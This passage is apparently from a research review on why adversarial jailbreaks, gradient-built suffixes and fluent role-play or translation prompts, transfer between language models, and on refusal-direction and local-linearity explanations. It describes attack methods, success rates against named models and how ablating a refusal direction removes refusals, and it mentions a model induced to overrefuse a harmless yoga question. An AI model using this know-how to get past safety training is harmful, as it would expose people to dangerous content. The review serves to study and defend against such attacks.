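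Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They could not tell whether OpenAI had patched its models in the meantime. In a preliminary test in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), jailbreaks transferred from open models to commercial ones succeeded 21% of the time.

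### What counts as a success

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If a model answers a harmful request with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison in which suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival attack on 89%. The researchers who ran it judged one reply per request for the suffixes and the best of 392 for the rival. A request with a 1% chance per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

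Taking many replies to the same request can produce successes without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. When they took one reply to each, none counted as a success. With 100 replies to each, a language model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand put the share at 42%. A transfer study that takes many replies from the target model therefore needs to take as many for the same request without the jailbreak.

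The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest kind counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time across three models in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The rate was 2.7% with the language-model judge, which also rated how specific and convincing each reply was. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

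A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of the real successes on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second model, the measured rate will be 46%. Since transfer always involves at least two models, such errors could make it look asymmetric when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues add that meaningless suffixes may provoke more confused replies, which judges tend to mistake for harmful ones. This would inflate the success rates of suffixes relative to readable jailbreaks.

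Studies also calculate transfer rates from different totals. Suppose an attacker builds 100 prompts on a source model and 40 of them work there. On the target, 20 of those 40 work, and so do 10 of the 60 that failed on the source. The success rate on the target is then 30%, but only 20% of all the prompts work on both models, and 50% of those that worked on the source also work on the target. A paper could report any of these numbers as "the transfer rate". A low success rate on the target may mean only that the attack was already weak on the source model.

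### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues dealt with some of these problems. They measured the gain from a suffix by subtracting the rate at which a model answered the same requests without it. They also replaced the list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. They rebuilt three of the source groups Zou and colleagues had used, made three suffixes on each, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models.

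Six of the 13 models were safety-trained with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour whichever of two replies people or another model prefer. The other seven were trained only by fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The suffixes did poorly on all six preference-optimised models, and the average gain was zero on three of those models. Some suffixes worked on fine-tuned models such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5, also fine-tuned, resisted them.

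Suffixes built on the preference-optimised models did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which come from the same developer and have similar training. The failure to transfer from the larger model to the smaller one is weak evidence against explanations based on similarity, because those suffixes barely worked on the larger model itself. They raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three failed on it completely. The failure in the other direction is more informative, because suffixes built on the smaller model worked on that model about half the time in a separate run scored by refusal phrases.

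Suffixes transferred much more easily between requests. In four fine-tuned models that Meade and colleagues examined closely, suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers more for 25 new requests than for the 25 used to build the suffixes.

### Large models, small models and newer models

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) studied transfer from large models to small ones as a possible defence. If a prompt that jailbreaks a large model usually jailbreaks a tiny one too, a developer can screen prompts by running them on the tiny model first, which takes little compute. They built attacks on three large models, two with at least 70 billion parameters, and tried them on six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters.

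For gradient-built suffixes, the transfer rate reached 0.88 for some pairs of models. It was high when the target was SmolLM-135M and much lower when it was SmolLM2-135M, a successor of the same size. Transfer also depended on the source model. On the two most susceptible targets, prompts about violence transferred 70% to 90% of the time if they came from Llama 3 or Phi-3, but often less than 20% of the time if they came from Qwen1.5.

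Cai and colleagues averaged over a target's replies instead of counting an attack as successful if any one reply succeeded, so drawing more replies did not push the rate up. Their formula counts joint success on both models, but they describe the pair-by-pair results as the share of source successes that carried over, so it is unclear which of these the 0.88 is. OPT-125M, one of the two easiest targets, is a pretrained model with no safety training, so a harmful reply from it does not show that a suffix overcame a refusal.

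*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Feiyue Xu and colleagues, has the widest comparison of attacks on newer models. They used 13 attack methods to build prompts on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, then tried the prompts on three open models. The average success rate ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method.

They also attacked ten models directly and found large differences between them. The method that transferred best succeeded more than 90% of the time on six of the models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. But a model that resisted one attack did not necessarily resist others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max were both among those four, but a method that disguises requests as harmless tasks succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Qwen2.5-Max.

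Even on a single model, a jailbreak's success rate can depend on the language of the request. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most robust models tested, but under one jailbreak GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali. The commercial models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may behave differently.

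### Suffixes and fluent jailbreaks

Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested produce fluent jailbreaks, which are readable text such as a role-play, a persuasive argument or a disguised task. Some of these transfer well. For example, prompts that rephrase a request as a persuasive argument succeeded on 35.8% of attempts against the targets, and their success rate there averaged 0.90 times their rate on the source. The attack with the highest success rate on the targets succeeded less than half as often there as on the source.

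Nguyen and colleagues tested one fixed science-fiction scenario on every model. According to their language-model judge, it succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 2, 32% to Vicuna and 50% to Qwen3. Without the scenario, Llama 2 and Qwen3 had answered none of the requests and Vicuna had answered 24%, so it had a large effect on Llama 2 and Qwen3 but little on Vicuna. A different judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the same attack at zero on all three models, so the measured success rates depend heavily on the judge.

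*Local linearity in the input* covers only small changes, so as it stands it can't explain the transfer of jailbreaks that rewrite most of the prompt. A fixed scenario also doesn't need a source model, so there is no source gradient for the target's gradient to align with. The claims about refusal directions and linear maps between models could still apply, because they concern activations.

Fluent jailbreaks can still transfer poorly. Cai and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through repeated mutation and selection. Its transfer rates were mostly below 0.2 and never above 0.53, well below the best rates for suffixes. The researchers think AutoDAN's prompts become tailored to the source model.

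Some suffixes also resemble fluent jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues found recognisable fragments of instructions in some of their suffixes, including a rough instruction to begin by agreeing. They found these fragments more often when they searched for suffixes using several requests and several models at once, which is also how they tried to make suffixes transfer. Some suffixes may therefore transfer partly because other models can follow the instructions in them, which would not require the models' gradients to be especially similar.

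### Why the target matters

For three of the 13 methods in *SoK*, the success rate was higher on the target than on the source on average, and for one of them the average ratio was 2.62. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt that narrowly fails against a well-defended source can still succeed against a weaker target. The ratio is also large partly because some source rates are small. The method with the 2.62 ratio succeeded on only 2.5% of direct attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its average success rate on targets was 11.4%, which would give a ratio of 4.6 with Claude as the source.

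These ratios suggest that transfer is asymmetric but don't establish it, because none of the three targets also served as a source. Ball and colleagues did compare transfer both ways, and found an asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The ratios fit the idea that refusal works like a threshold along a direction, which predicts more transfer from models that are harder to jailbreak to easier ones than the reverse. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes built on preference-optimised models did not reliably work even on weaker models. This seems to contradict the idea, but many of those suffixes had never worked on their own source model, and a fair test would include only those that had.

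The clearest evidence that a target's training matters comes from models that share a starting point. Meade and colleagues took the pretrained Llama2-7B, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned a copy on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, the version Meta had trained with preference optimisation. The copy refused almost as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests, compared with none. But suffixes built directly on the copy succeeded after only a few search steps, while Llama2-7B-Chat was much slower and harder to break.

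A second copy, fine-tuned on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, answered about 2% of plain harmful requests. Suffixes from other models transferred to it readily, whereas suffixes from 21 groups of source models had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat. This comparison doesn't isolate preference optimisation as the cause, because Meta's safety training was also much more extensive. Still, two models can start from the same weights, refuse nearly all the same plain harmful requests, and differ greatly in how easily a suffix jailbreaks them, so a measure of similarity based only on ordinary prompts could miss that difference.

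## Are language models locally linear in their input?

The 2014 argument about images assumes an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, in whichever direction helps. Someone who types text into a language model can only swap one token for another. The swap changes all the components of the embedding at once, and the attacker can't choose the amounts separately or make the change smaller.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares how much control an attacker gets from choosing input tokens and from changing activations directly. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations of 512 numbers, choosing a token gives the attacker about 16 bits of control, while setting that token's activation gives about 8,000. In a model with 70 million parameters, Fort had to replace about 8 input tokens to dictate one output token, but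 could do the same by changing about a twenty-fourth of one token's activation.

Fort calculated that each bit of control was equally effective in the two attacks to within a factor of two, so the activation attack was stronger mainly because it controlled more bits. This agrees with the part of the 2014 argument that depends on the size of the input, but it doesn't test whether the model is linear.

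Swapping a token is a hard case for a first-order approximation because it moves the embedding a long way and, with a limited choice of tokens, most of that move may be at right angles to the gradient. As a rough calculation, suppose that the 50,000 possible replacements for a token move its embedding in random directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The replacement that best matches the gradient would then have a cosine of only about 0.2 with it, so about 96% of the squared length of the move would be at right angles to the gradient. The first-order approximation predicts no effect from that part of the move, so any effect it has must come from curvature. Real embeddings are not random, so the actual share may differ.

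### Estimating the effect of a new token

The first-order estimate for replacing a token is

predicted change in output ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The gradient is the one at the old embedding. Suppose embeddings have two components, the old one is (1, 2), the new one is (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The difference between the embeddings is (2, −1), so the predicted change is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. But if the gradient changes to (−1.5, −1) halfway between the two embeddings, the second half of the move cancels the first, and the true change is zero.

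The estimate is useful because it takes little compute. One gradient computation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is a million estimates, while measuring the true effects would take a million runs of the model.

Automated searches for adversarial suffixes use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. They then run the model on candidates from the shortlist, keep the one that does best, and compute a new gradient for the next round. If the estimate were accurate, the first candidate on the list would be the best, and there would be no need to test the others. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlitchMiner* that two well-known searches of this kind, including the one Zou and colleagues used to build their suffixes, test large batches of candidates to make up for errors in the estimate.

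No single gradient accounts for a finished suffix, because the search takes many steps and each gradient describes only one of them.

### How accurate is the estimate?

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimate directly, though not on jailbreaks. The researchers were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such directions, they took prompts from earlier searches and tried replacement tokens from among the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, whereas an accurate ranking would have clustered them near the top. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, so the estimate was better at finding the occasional very good replacement than at separating helpful ones from useless ones.

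All 1,024 of these tokens already had favourable estimates, so the test may understate how much the gradient helps. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates did produce more improvements. They also drew tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. Some of the tokens that helped ranked at the very bottom by gradient, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. The estimates are therefore somewhat informative, but they have large errors, some of them systematic.

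Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the distance between tokens in embedding space. They were searching for glitch tokens, which a model handles abnormally, often because they were rare in its training data. The search worked well when they applied the estimate only to a token's nearest neighbours, and it generally found fewer glitch tokens as they widened the neighbourhood. This is consistent with the estimate getting worse with distance. But earlier researchers had observed that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, so a search near one glitch token may find others even if the estimate is no more accurate there.

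*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) also reached this diagnosis. The researchers were searching for pairs of tokens whose activations had a chosen degree of similarity. The search worked in the last layer, but in earlier layers the tokens with the best estimates did not consistently bring it closer to its goal. The researchers suspected that the steps were too large and began to exclude the tokens with the most extreme estimates.

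The estimate might work better for earlier layers, because a change in the input passes through fewer nonlinear steps to reach them. Consistent with this, Cardoso and colleagues' gradient-guided search did better than a search without gradients when the target direction was in the first layers, and slightly worse when it was in the last ones. But the two studies had different goals and found opposite trends, so they don't settle how the estimate's accuracy depends on depth.

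Another way to test the estimate is to compare gradient-guided token changes with random ones. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using six small models and passages from Wikipedia. They randomly chose up to 30% of the positions in each passage. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tested them, and kept the one that most increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. For comparison, they put a random token at each position that the guided attack had changed.

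In the smallest GPT-2 model, the loss was 3.92 on the original text, 8.52 after random swaps and 11.03 after guided swaps. Random swaps therefore raised the loss about 65% as much as guided swaps did. Guided swaps raised the loss more in all six models, and also when Chan and colleagues limited the swaps to 5% of the positions.

The gradient accounts for only part of the gap between 8.52 and 11.03. The guided attack kept the best of 50 tested candidates, while the random one got a single draw at each position, and the best of 50 random tokens would also have beaten a single draw. Limiting the shortlist to the gradient's first choice gives a better measure of the gradient's own contribution. The loss was then 8.91, not much above the 8.52 for random swaps, compared with 11.65 for a shortlist of 100. The 8.91 may slightly understate the gradient's contribution, because the attack skipped any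 swap that failed to raise the loss and so may have changed fewer tokens than the random control did. Even so, much of the attack's strength came from testing candidates.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, with added strings instead of swaps. They trained models of many sizes as classifiers, for example to detect spam, and attacked them by adding ten tokens to the text. The gradient-guided attack ran for 2 or 10 rounds, depending on the task, and the random attack for up to 1,280. These counts aren't directly comparable, because each guided round tests a whole batch of candidates. On the tasks with ten guided rounds, both attacks could test about 1,280 texts.

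Howe and colleagues treat the gradient-guided attack as the stronger one, and it still worked on models they had trained to resist random strings. That training reduced the attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% in the smaller models, and it helped larger models less. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the guided attack improves on its best string from one round to the next, whereas the random attack starts again with ten new tokens each time. A random search that kept its best string would be a fairer control.

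Sotoudeh and Thakur found that image networks are not accurately linear over the length of an attack either. But an attacker can often fool an image network with one gradient and one step, without any checks. In text, the token that the gradient ranks highest may do little better than a random one. Local linearity therefore describes language models less accurately than it describes image networks, over the steps that an attack on each requires.

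### An exact linear map that holds at one point

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) seems to contradict this. It showed that, for a given text, one can reproduce a language model's output by multiplying each input embedding by a matrix and adding the results, with a relative error of about one part in a million. Golden demonstrated this for several families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

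The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in these models multiplies something linear in its input by a factor that also depends on the input. For example, attention (the step that brings in information from earlier tokens) takes a weighted sum of vectors, where the vectors are linear in the input but the weights are not. Golden holds all such factors fixed at their values for the given text, so the remaining computation is linear.

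The earlier example f(x) = x², written as x multiplied by x, shows the effect of this. At x = 3, we can hold the first x fixed at 3 and let only the second vary. The function becomes 3x, which gives the correct output of 9. But its slope is 3, while the true gradient is 6, so the frozen version is wrong about how the output changes with x. If x rises to 3.1, it gives 9.3, when the true output is 9.61.

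Local linearity in Goodfellow's sense is about what happens when the input changes. Golden says that the map holds only for the text at which it is computed and not for nearby inputs, because the model is strongly nonlinear. The existence of such a map is not evidence of linearity by itself, since for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns the first into the second. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own computation and may help researchers interpret it, but they can't predict the effect of a token swap.

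Golden also tried the ordinary Jacobian, the table of true gradients for all the components of the output. Multiplying it by the input did not reproduce the output. A locally linear function can fail this test. For example, f(x) = 2x + 1 is a straight line, but its gradient multiplied by x gives 2x rather than 2x + 1. So the result neither supports nor refutes the 2014 explanation.

### Is the model more linear in later layers?

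Researchers can avoid the large jumps between tokens by changing activations, which they can move by any amount in any direction. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) did this with successful jailbreaks, using a method they call LOCA. They paired each harmful request that a model refused with a jailbreak that got the model to answer it. They then shifted the jailbreak's activations towards those of the refused request, changing the activation at one token along one direction at a time. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, each ideally corresponding to a concept people can recognise.

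LOCA uses a first-order estimate to choose each change. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to make the model start its reply the same way it had started its refusal. Two earlier methods usually failed to do this even with 20 changes.

Kumar and Ahuja also compared the estimates with the actual effects of 28,000 changes across 200 jailbreaks and seven layers of Llama. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.81, so a straight-line fit to the predictions would account for about 65% of the variation in the actual effects. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest they tested, and much smaller by layer 7. They did not test the input embeddings, but the pattern suggests the estimates would be worse there, because a change at the input passes through every layer before reaching the output.

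A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since estimates that were always double the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. These changes were also much smaller than a token swap, because each one altered a token's activation along only one direction. The estimates may therefore have correlated well partly because the changes were small, and not only because they were made later in the model.

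LOCA also tests whether the effects of changes add up, as they should in a locally linear model. It computes a new gradient after each change before choosing the next. Kumar and Ahuja compared this with a version that ranked all the changes once at the start, using Gemma 2 2B. The single ranking would have worked as well if the effects simply added up, but it did worse on every measure. Even when the first-order estimate is fairly good for one change, it is less reliable for several together.

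Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA because they suspected that different jailbreaks succeed by changing different concepts. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because they interpreted only one jailbreak in detail, a role-play in which Llama was supposedly operating in a special developer mode. They restored the refusal by strengthening a direction at layer 11 that is active on harmful requests and weakening another that is active on requests for computer code. The role-play may have made the request look more like a programming task.

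At layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes, which were much harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. Another reason to be cautious about these explanations is that LOCA has to pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, and pairing them at random worked about as well as pairing them in order.

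The first-order estimate was even more accurate in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which studied step-by-step reasoning rather than jailbreaks. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight school mathematics problems. It shrank one token's activation at one layer by a chosen fraction and measured how much less probable the model's final answer became. For the activations that mattered most to the answer, the median effect was within about 10% of the prediction. But many individual predictions could still be inaccurate, and shrinking an activation is a simpler change than replacing it with another token's.

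*Local linearity in the input* therefore does not describe how language models respond to token swaps. Tokens with better estimated effects do tend weakly to have better actual effects, which is enough to guide a search that checks its candidates. From the early-middle layers onwards, the first-order approximation is fairly good for single, limited changes to activations. This isn't enough to support the 2014 explanation, because an attacker who can only type text has to act through the early layers, where the approximation is worst. A different linear explanation is still possible, in which the model turns text into activations in a highly nonlinear way, but changes in those activations affect refusal roughly in proportion to their size.

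### Do different models have similar gradients?

Even an accurate first-order approximation would explain transfer only if the source and target models' gradients were aligned. Demontis and colleagues found that this alignment helped predict transfer between image classifiers. None of the token-swap or activation experiments described above compared the gradients of two language models, so they provide no evidence about whether alignment also helps predict jailbreak transfer.

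If two models share a vocabulary, researchers could use each model's gradient to predict how the same token swaps would affect refusal, then compare the predictions. But these predictions are unreliable even within one model, so agreement between them would not show that the swaps have similar effects in both. Researchers would also have to make the swaps and measure the actual effects. If the actual effects agreed but the predictions did not, the models would share weaknesses for some reason other than aligned gradients.

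A high cosine could be misleading too. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) compared the gradients for statements of fact with the gradients for their negations, within single models, using Qwen3 and Olmo3. These gradients describe how a statement's score changes with the model's weights, not with its input. The cosines were about 0.85. They would have been −1 if adjusting the weights to make a statement more probable automatically made its negation less probable.

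A statement and its negation share most of their words, which may be why their gradients are so similar. Gradients from two language models at the same prompt could likewise have high cosine similarity because of features unrelated to refusal. A study of gradient alignment would therefore need a baseline, such as the gradient alignment between the same two models on harmless requests. Only alignment above that baseline would suggest that the models share a weakness in their safety training.

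## Does movement along a refusal direction decide which suffixes transfer?

If refusal depends on how far activations lie along a refusal direction, a suffix should transfer when it moves them far enough back in both models. To test this, researchers need a direction that controls refusal and a measure of how far each suffix moves activations along it.

### Finding a direction that controls refusal

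In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that a developer puts around a user's text. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gave a candidate direction for each layer and each of these tokens.

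They then chose one candidate per model by intervening on the activations. If r is the candidate scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (r · x) r

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues removed the candidate direction at every layer and token, so that the model could not represent anything along it. They also added the candidate to the activations at one layer. They looked for a candidate that stopped refusals of harmful instructions when removed and caused refusals of harmless ones when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

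The chosen directions had the same two effects on new instructions. For example, adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so general damage to the models does not explain why they started answering harmful requests. These results are much better evidence for *linear encoding of refusal* than a direction that only predicts refusals would be.

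Arditi and colleagues note that the direction may represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse, rather than refusal itself. In some models, something besides the direction also prevents harmful answers. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with its default one.

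To see whether a suffix works through this direction, they ran Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the models, on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused. They gave it each instruction alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it pointed along that direction about as little as it did for harmless instructions. But they tested only one adversarial suffix, which they already knew worked on many requests, so they couldn't tell whether less effective suffixes move activations less.

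Readable jailbreaks can have a similar effect. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) studied 24 kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, including role-plays and requests split into pieces. They computed a direction for harmfulness from matched pairs of harmful and harmless questions. Successful jailbreaks generally made the model's activations less aligned with this direction, but some kinds had a smaller effect than others.

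They also calculated the average shift in activations that each kind of jailbreak caused, and subtracted this shift while Vicuna was replying to other kinds. One shift came from a jailbreak that discourages the model from refusing. Subtracting it stopped all the previously successful examples of ten other kinds and 95% of an eleventh. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, between 40% and 100% of the examples still worked, depending on the kind. Different jailbreaks therefore seem to share part of their effect on Vicuna's activations.

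### Push and sideways shift

A test of the refusal-direction account needs suffixes that vary widely in how well they work. Ball and colleagues, whose study of suffix transfer supplied some of the predictions in the first section, built 10,000 of them for each of four models. They described each combination of a request and a suffix with three numbers. Let v be the model's refusal direction, a its activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ its activation when the suffix follows the request. Then

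refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at right angles to v

Suppose the refusal direction v is (1, 0), the request alone gives the activation (8, 1), and adding a suffix changes this to (3, 5). The refusal connectivity is 8, the request's component along v. The suffix push is 8 − 3 = 5, the drop in that component. The orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4, the distance the activation moved perpendicular to v. In a real model, the activation can move perpendicular to v in thousands of ways, and the orthogonal shift measures only the distance.

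The four models were Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For each model, Ball and colleagues ran the suffix search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, using a different random starting point each time. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Another language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with 98.65% of its judgments.

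They analysed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the probability p that a suffix jailbreaks a request as

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + β₁ × connectivity + β₂ × push + β₃ × orthogonal shift + products of these features + adjustments for the request and the suffix

The regression needs these adjustments because the pairs are not independent. Some requests succeed with almost any suffix, and some suffixes work on almost any request. Without the adjustments, the regression would count all 990,000 pairs as separate pieces of evidence, even though they were built from only 100 requests.

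The table gives the coefficients for transfer between requests within each model, and for transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Ball and colleagues rescaled the features, so each coefficient shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
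| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Share of variance explained by the features | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Share explained with the adjustments included | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

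### What predicts success within a model

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed. For an average pair in Qwen, the regression's constant of −3.51 implies a success probability of about 3%. Increasing only the push by one standard deviation raises this to about 39%. In Llama 3.2, where successes were much rarer, the same increase raises the probability from about 0.14% to 0.41%.

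Because the regression includes both the starting position and the push, it effectively tests where the activation ends up. If a request starts at b along the refusal direction and the suffix moves it to e, the push is b − e, and the two main terms, before rescaling, become

β₁b + β₂(b − e) = (β₁ + β₂)b − β₂e

If refusal depends only on whether the final position exceeds some threshold, the starting position should have no separate effect, so β₁ should equal −β₂. We can't test this equality with the published coefficients, because Ball and colleagues rescaled each feature by its own standard deviation. But the coefficient is negative for connectivity and positive for push, as the threshold account predicts.

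The same calculation shows why the push alone can be misleading. Suppose the threshold is 3. A suffix that moves one request from 8 to 4 fails despite a push of 4, while a suffix that moves another from 5 to 2 succeeds with a push of only 3. Something like this may have happened in Vicuna. In an earlier version of the analysis, the push had a coefficient of −0.05 when it was the only feature in the regression and 1.12 when the other features were included.

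Llama 3.2 fits the account less well. The features explain only 19% of the variance, compared with 66% once the regression includes adjustments for particular requests and suffixes. So the measured push, starting position and sideways distance don't account for most of what makes a request vulnerable or a suffix effective in this model. Refusal connectivity also had no significant effect, but its effect is harder to estimate than that of the push because it varies only between the 100 requests.

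If refusal depended strictly on one direction, shifts orthogonal to it would make no difference. Ball and colleagues found that these shifts had significant effects in all four models, positive in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. An earlier version of the analysis, which didn't adjust for requests and suffixes and used far fewer pairs for two of the models, gave positive coefficients in all four. The sign therefore depends on both the model and the statistical method. The results count against the strict one-direction account, but they don't show that orthogonal shifts generally help an attack. Orthogonal shifts could also appear to matter because the estimated direction is slightly wrong, in which case some movement along the true direction would be measured as orthogonal.

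Ball and colleagues also tested the simpler idea that a suffix works best on requests similar in meaning to the one the attacker built it for. Similarity had a positive effect in every model, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variance, and less than 1% when they measured it with a separate model designed to compare sentences. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others. This suggests that suffixes act on something common to many refusals, which must be true if the refusal-direction account is right.

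### Between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. The threshold account predicts this difference if harmful requests lie further beyond the threshold in Llama 3.2 than in Qwen.

But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, while Llama 3.2 was much harder. Even if the two models' suffixes were equally strong, more would transfer to Qwen than to Llama 3.2. The asymmetry shows that the target matters, but not that building a suffix on a harder model makes it stronger. To test that, researchers could try both sets of suffixes on a third model. If the source matters as the threshold account predicts, the suffixes from Llama 3.2 should succeed more often.

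For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression gave a pattern similar to the one within Qwen. Success was more likely with a larger push and less likely when the request had high refusal connectivity, and the features explained 35% of the variance. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, they explained 4%, and none of their effects was significant.

The 4% is weak evidence against the refusal-direction account, because very few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2. The regression's constant was −23.25, which implies that an average pair has less than one chance in ten billion of succeeding. The features and the adjustments for individual requests and suffixes together appeared to explain 98% of the variance. Values this extreme suggest that the adjustments for particular requests and suffixes accounted for the handful of successes. With so few successes among 9,900 pairs, the regression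 could not have detected even a fairly strong effect of the push.

### Does the push explain transfer or restate it?

Ball and colleagues measured the push after the suffix had acted, on the same prompt whose outcome they were predicting. They also measured it at the layer where changes along the refusal direction best control the model's behaviour. We should therefore expect a strong relationship between the push and success for any attack that works by suppressing refusal. That relationship doesn't explain why some suffixes cause a large push and others don't.

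The relationship is still informative, since a suffix could have worked without affecting this direction, such as by changing only what happens in later layers. In separate work from 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues reported that adversarial suffixes did not greatly alter a model's representation of harmfulness, and Arditi and colleagues point out that their own result for the refusal direction differs. The large regressions support the view that suppressing this direction is usually part of how a suffix succeeds.

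Ball and colleagues don't specify which model they measured the push in for their two cross-model regressions, and this affects what the results show about transfer. If they measured it in the target, the result for Llama 3.2 to Qwen means that suffixes jailbreak Qwen when they suppress refusal in Qwen. That would extend the within-model result to suffixes built on another model, but it would leave open why a suffix built on Llama 3.2 suppresses refusal in Qwen. If they measured it in the source, a suffix's push in one model would predict its success in another, which is much closer to an explanation of transfer.

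The coefficients give mixed evidence about which model the measurements came from. The coefficient for refusal connectivity, −1.26, is almost the same as within Qwen and unlike the −0.18 within Llama 3.2, which suggests that the measurements came from the target. But the coefficient for the orthogonal shift, 0.53, matches the one within Llama 3.2.

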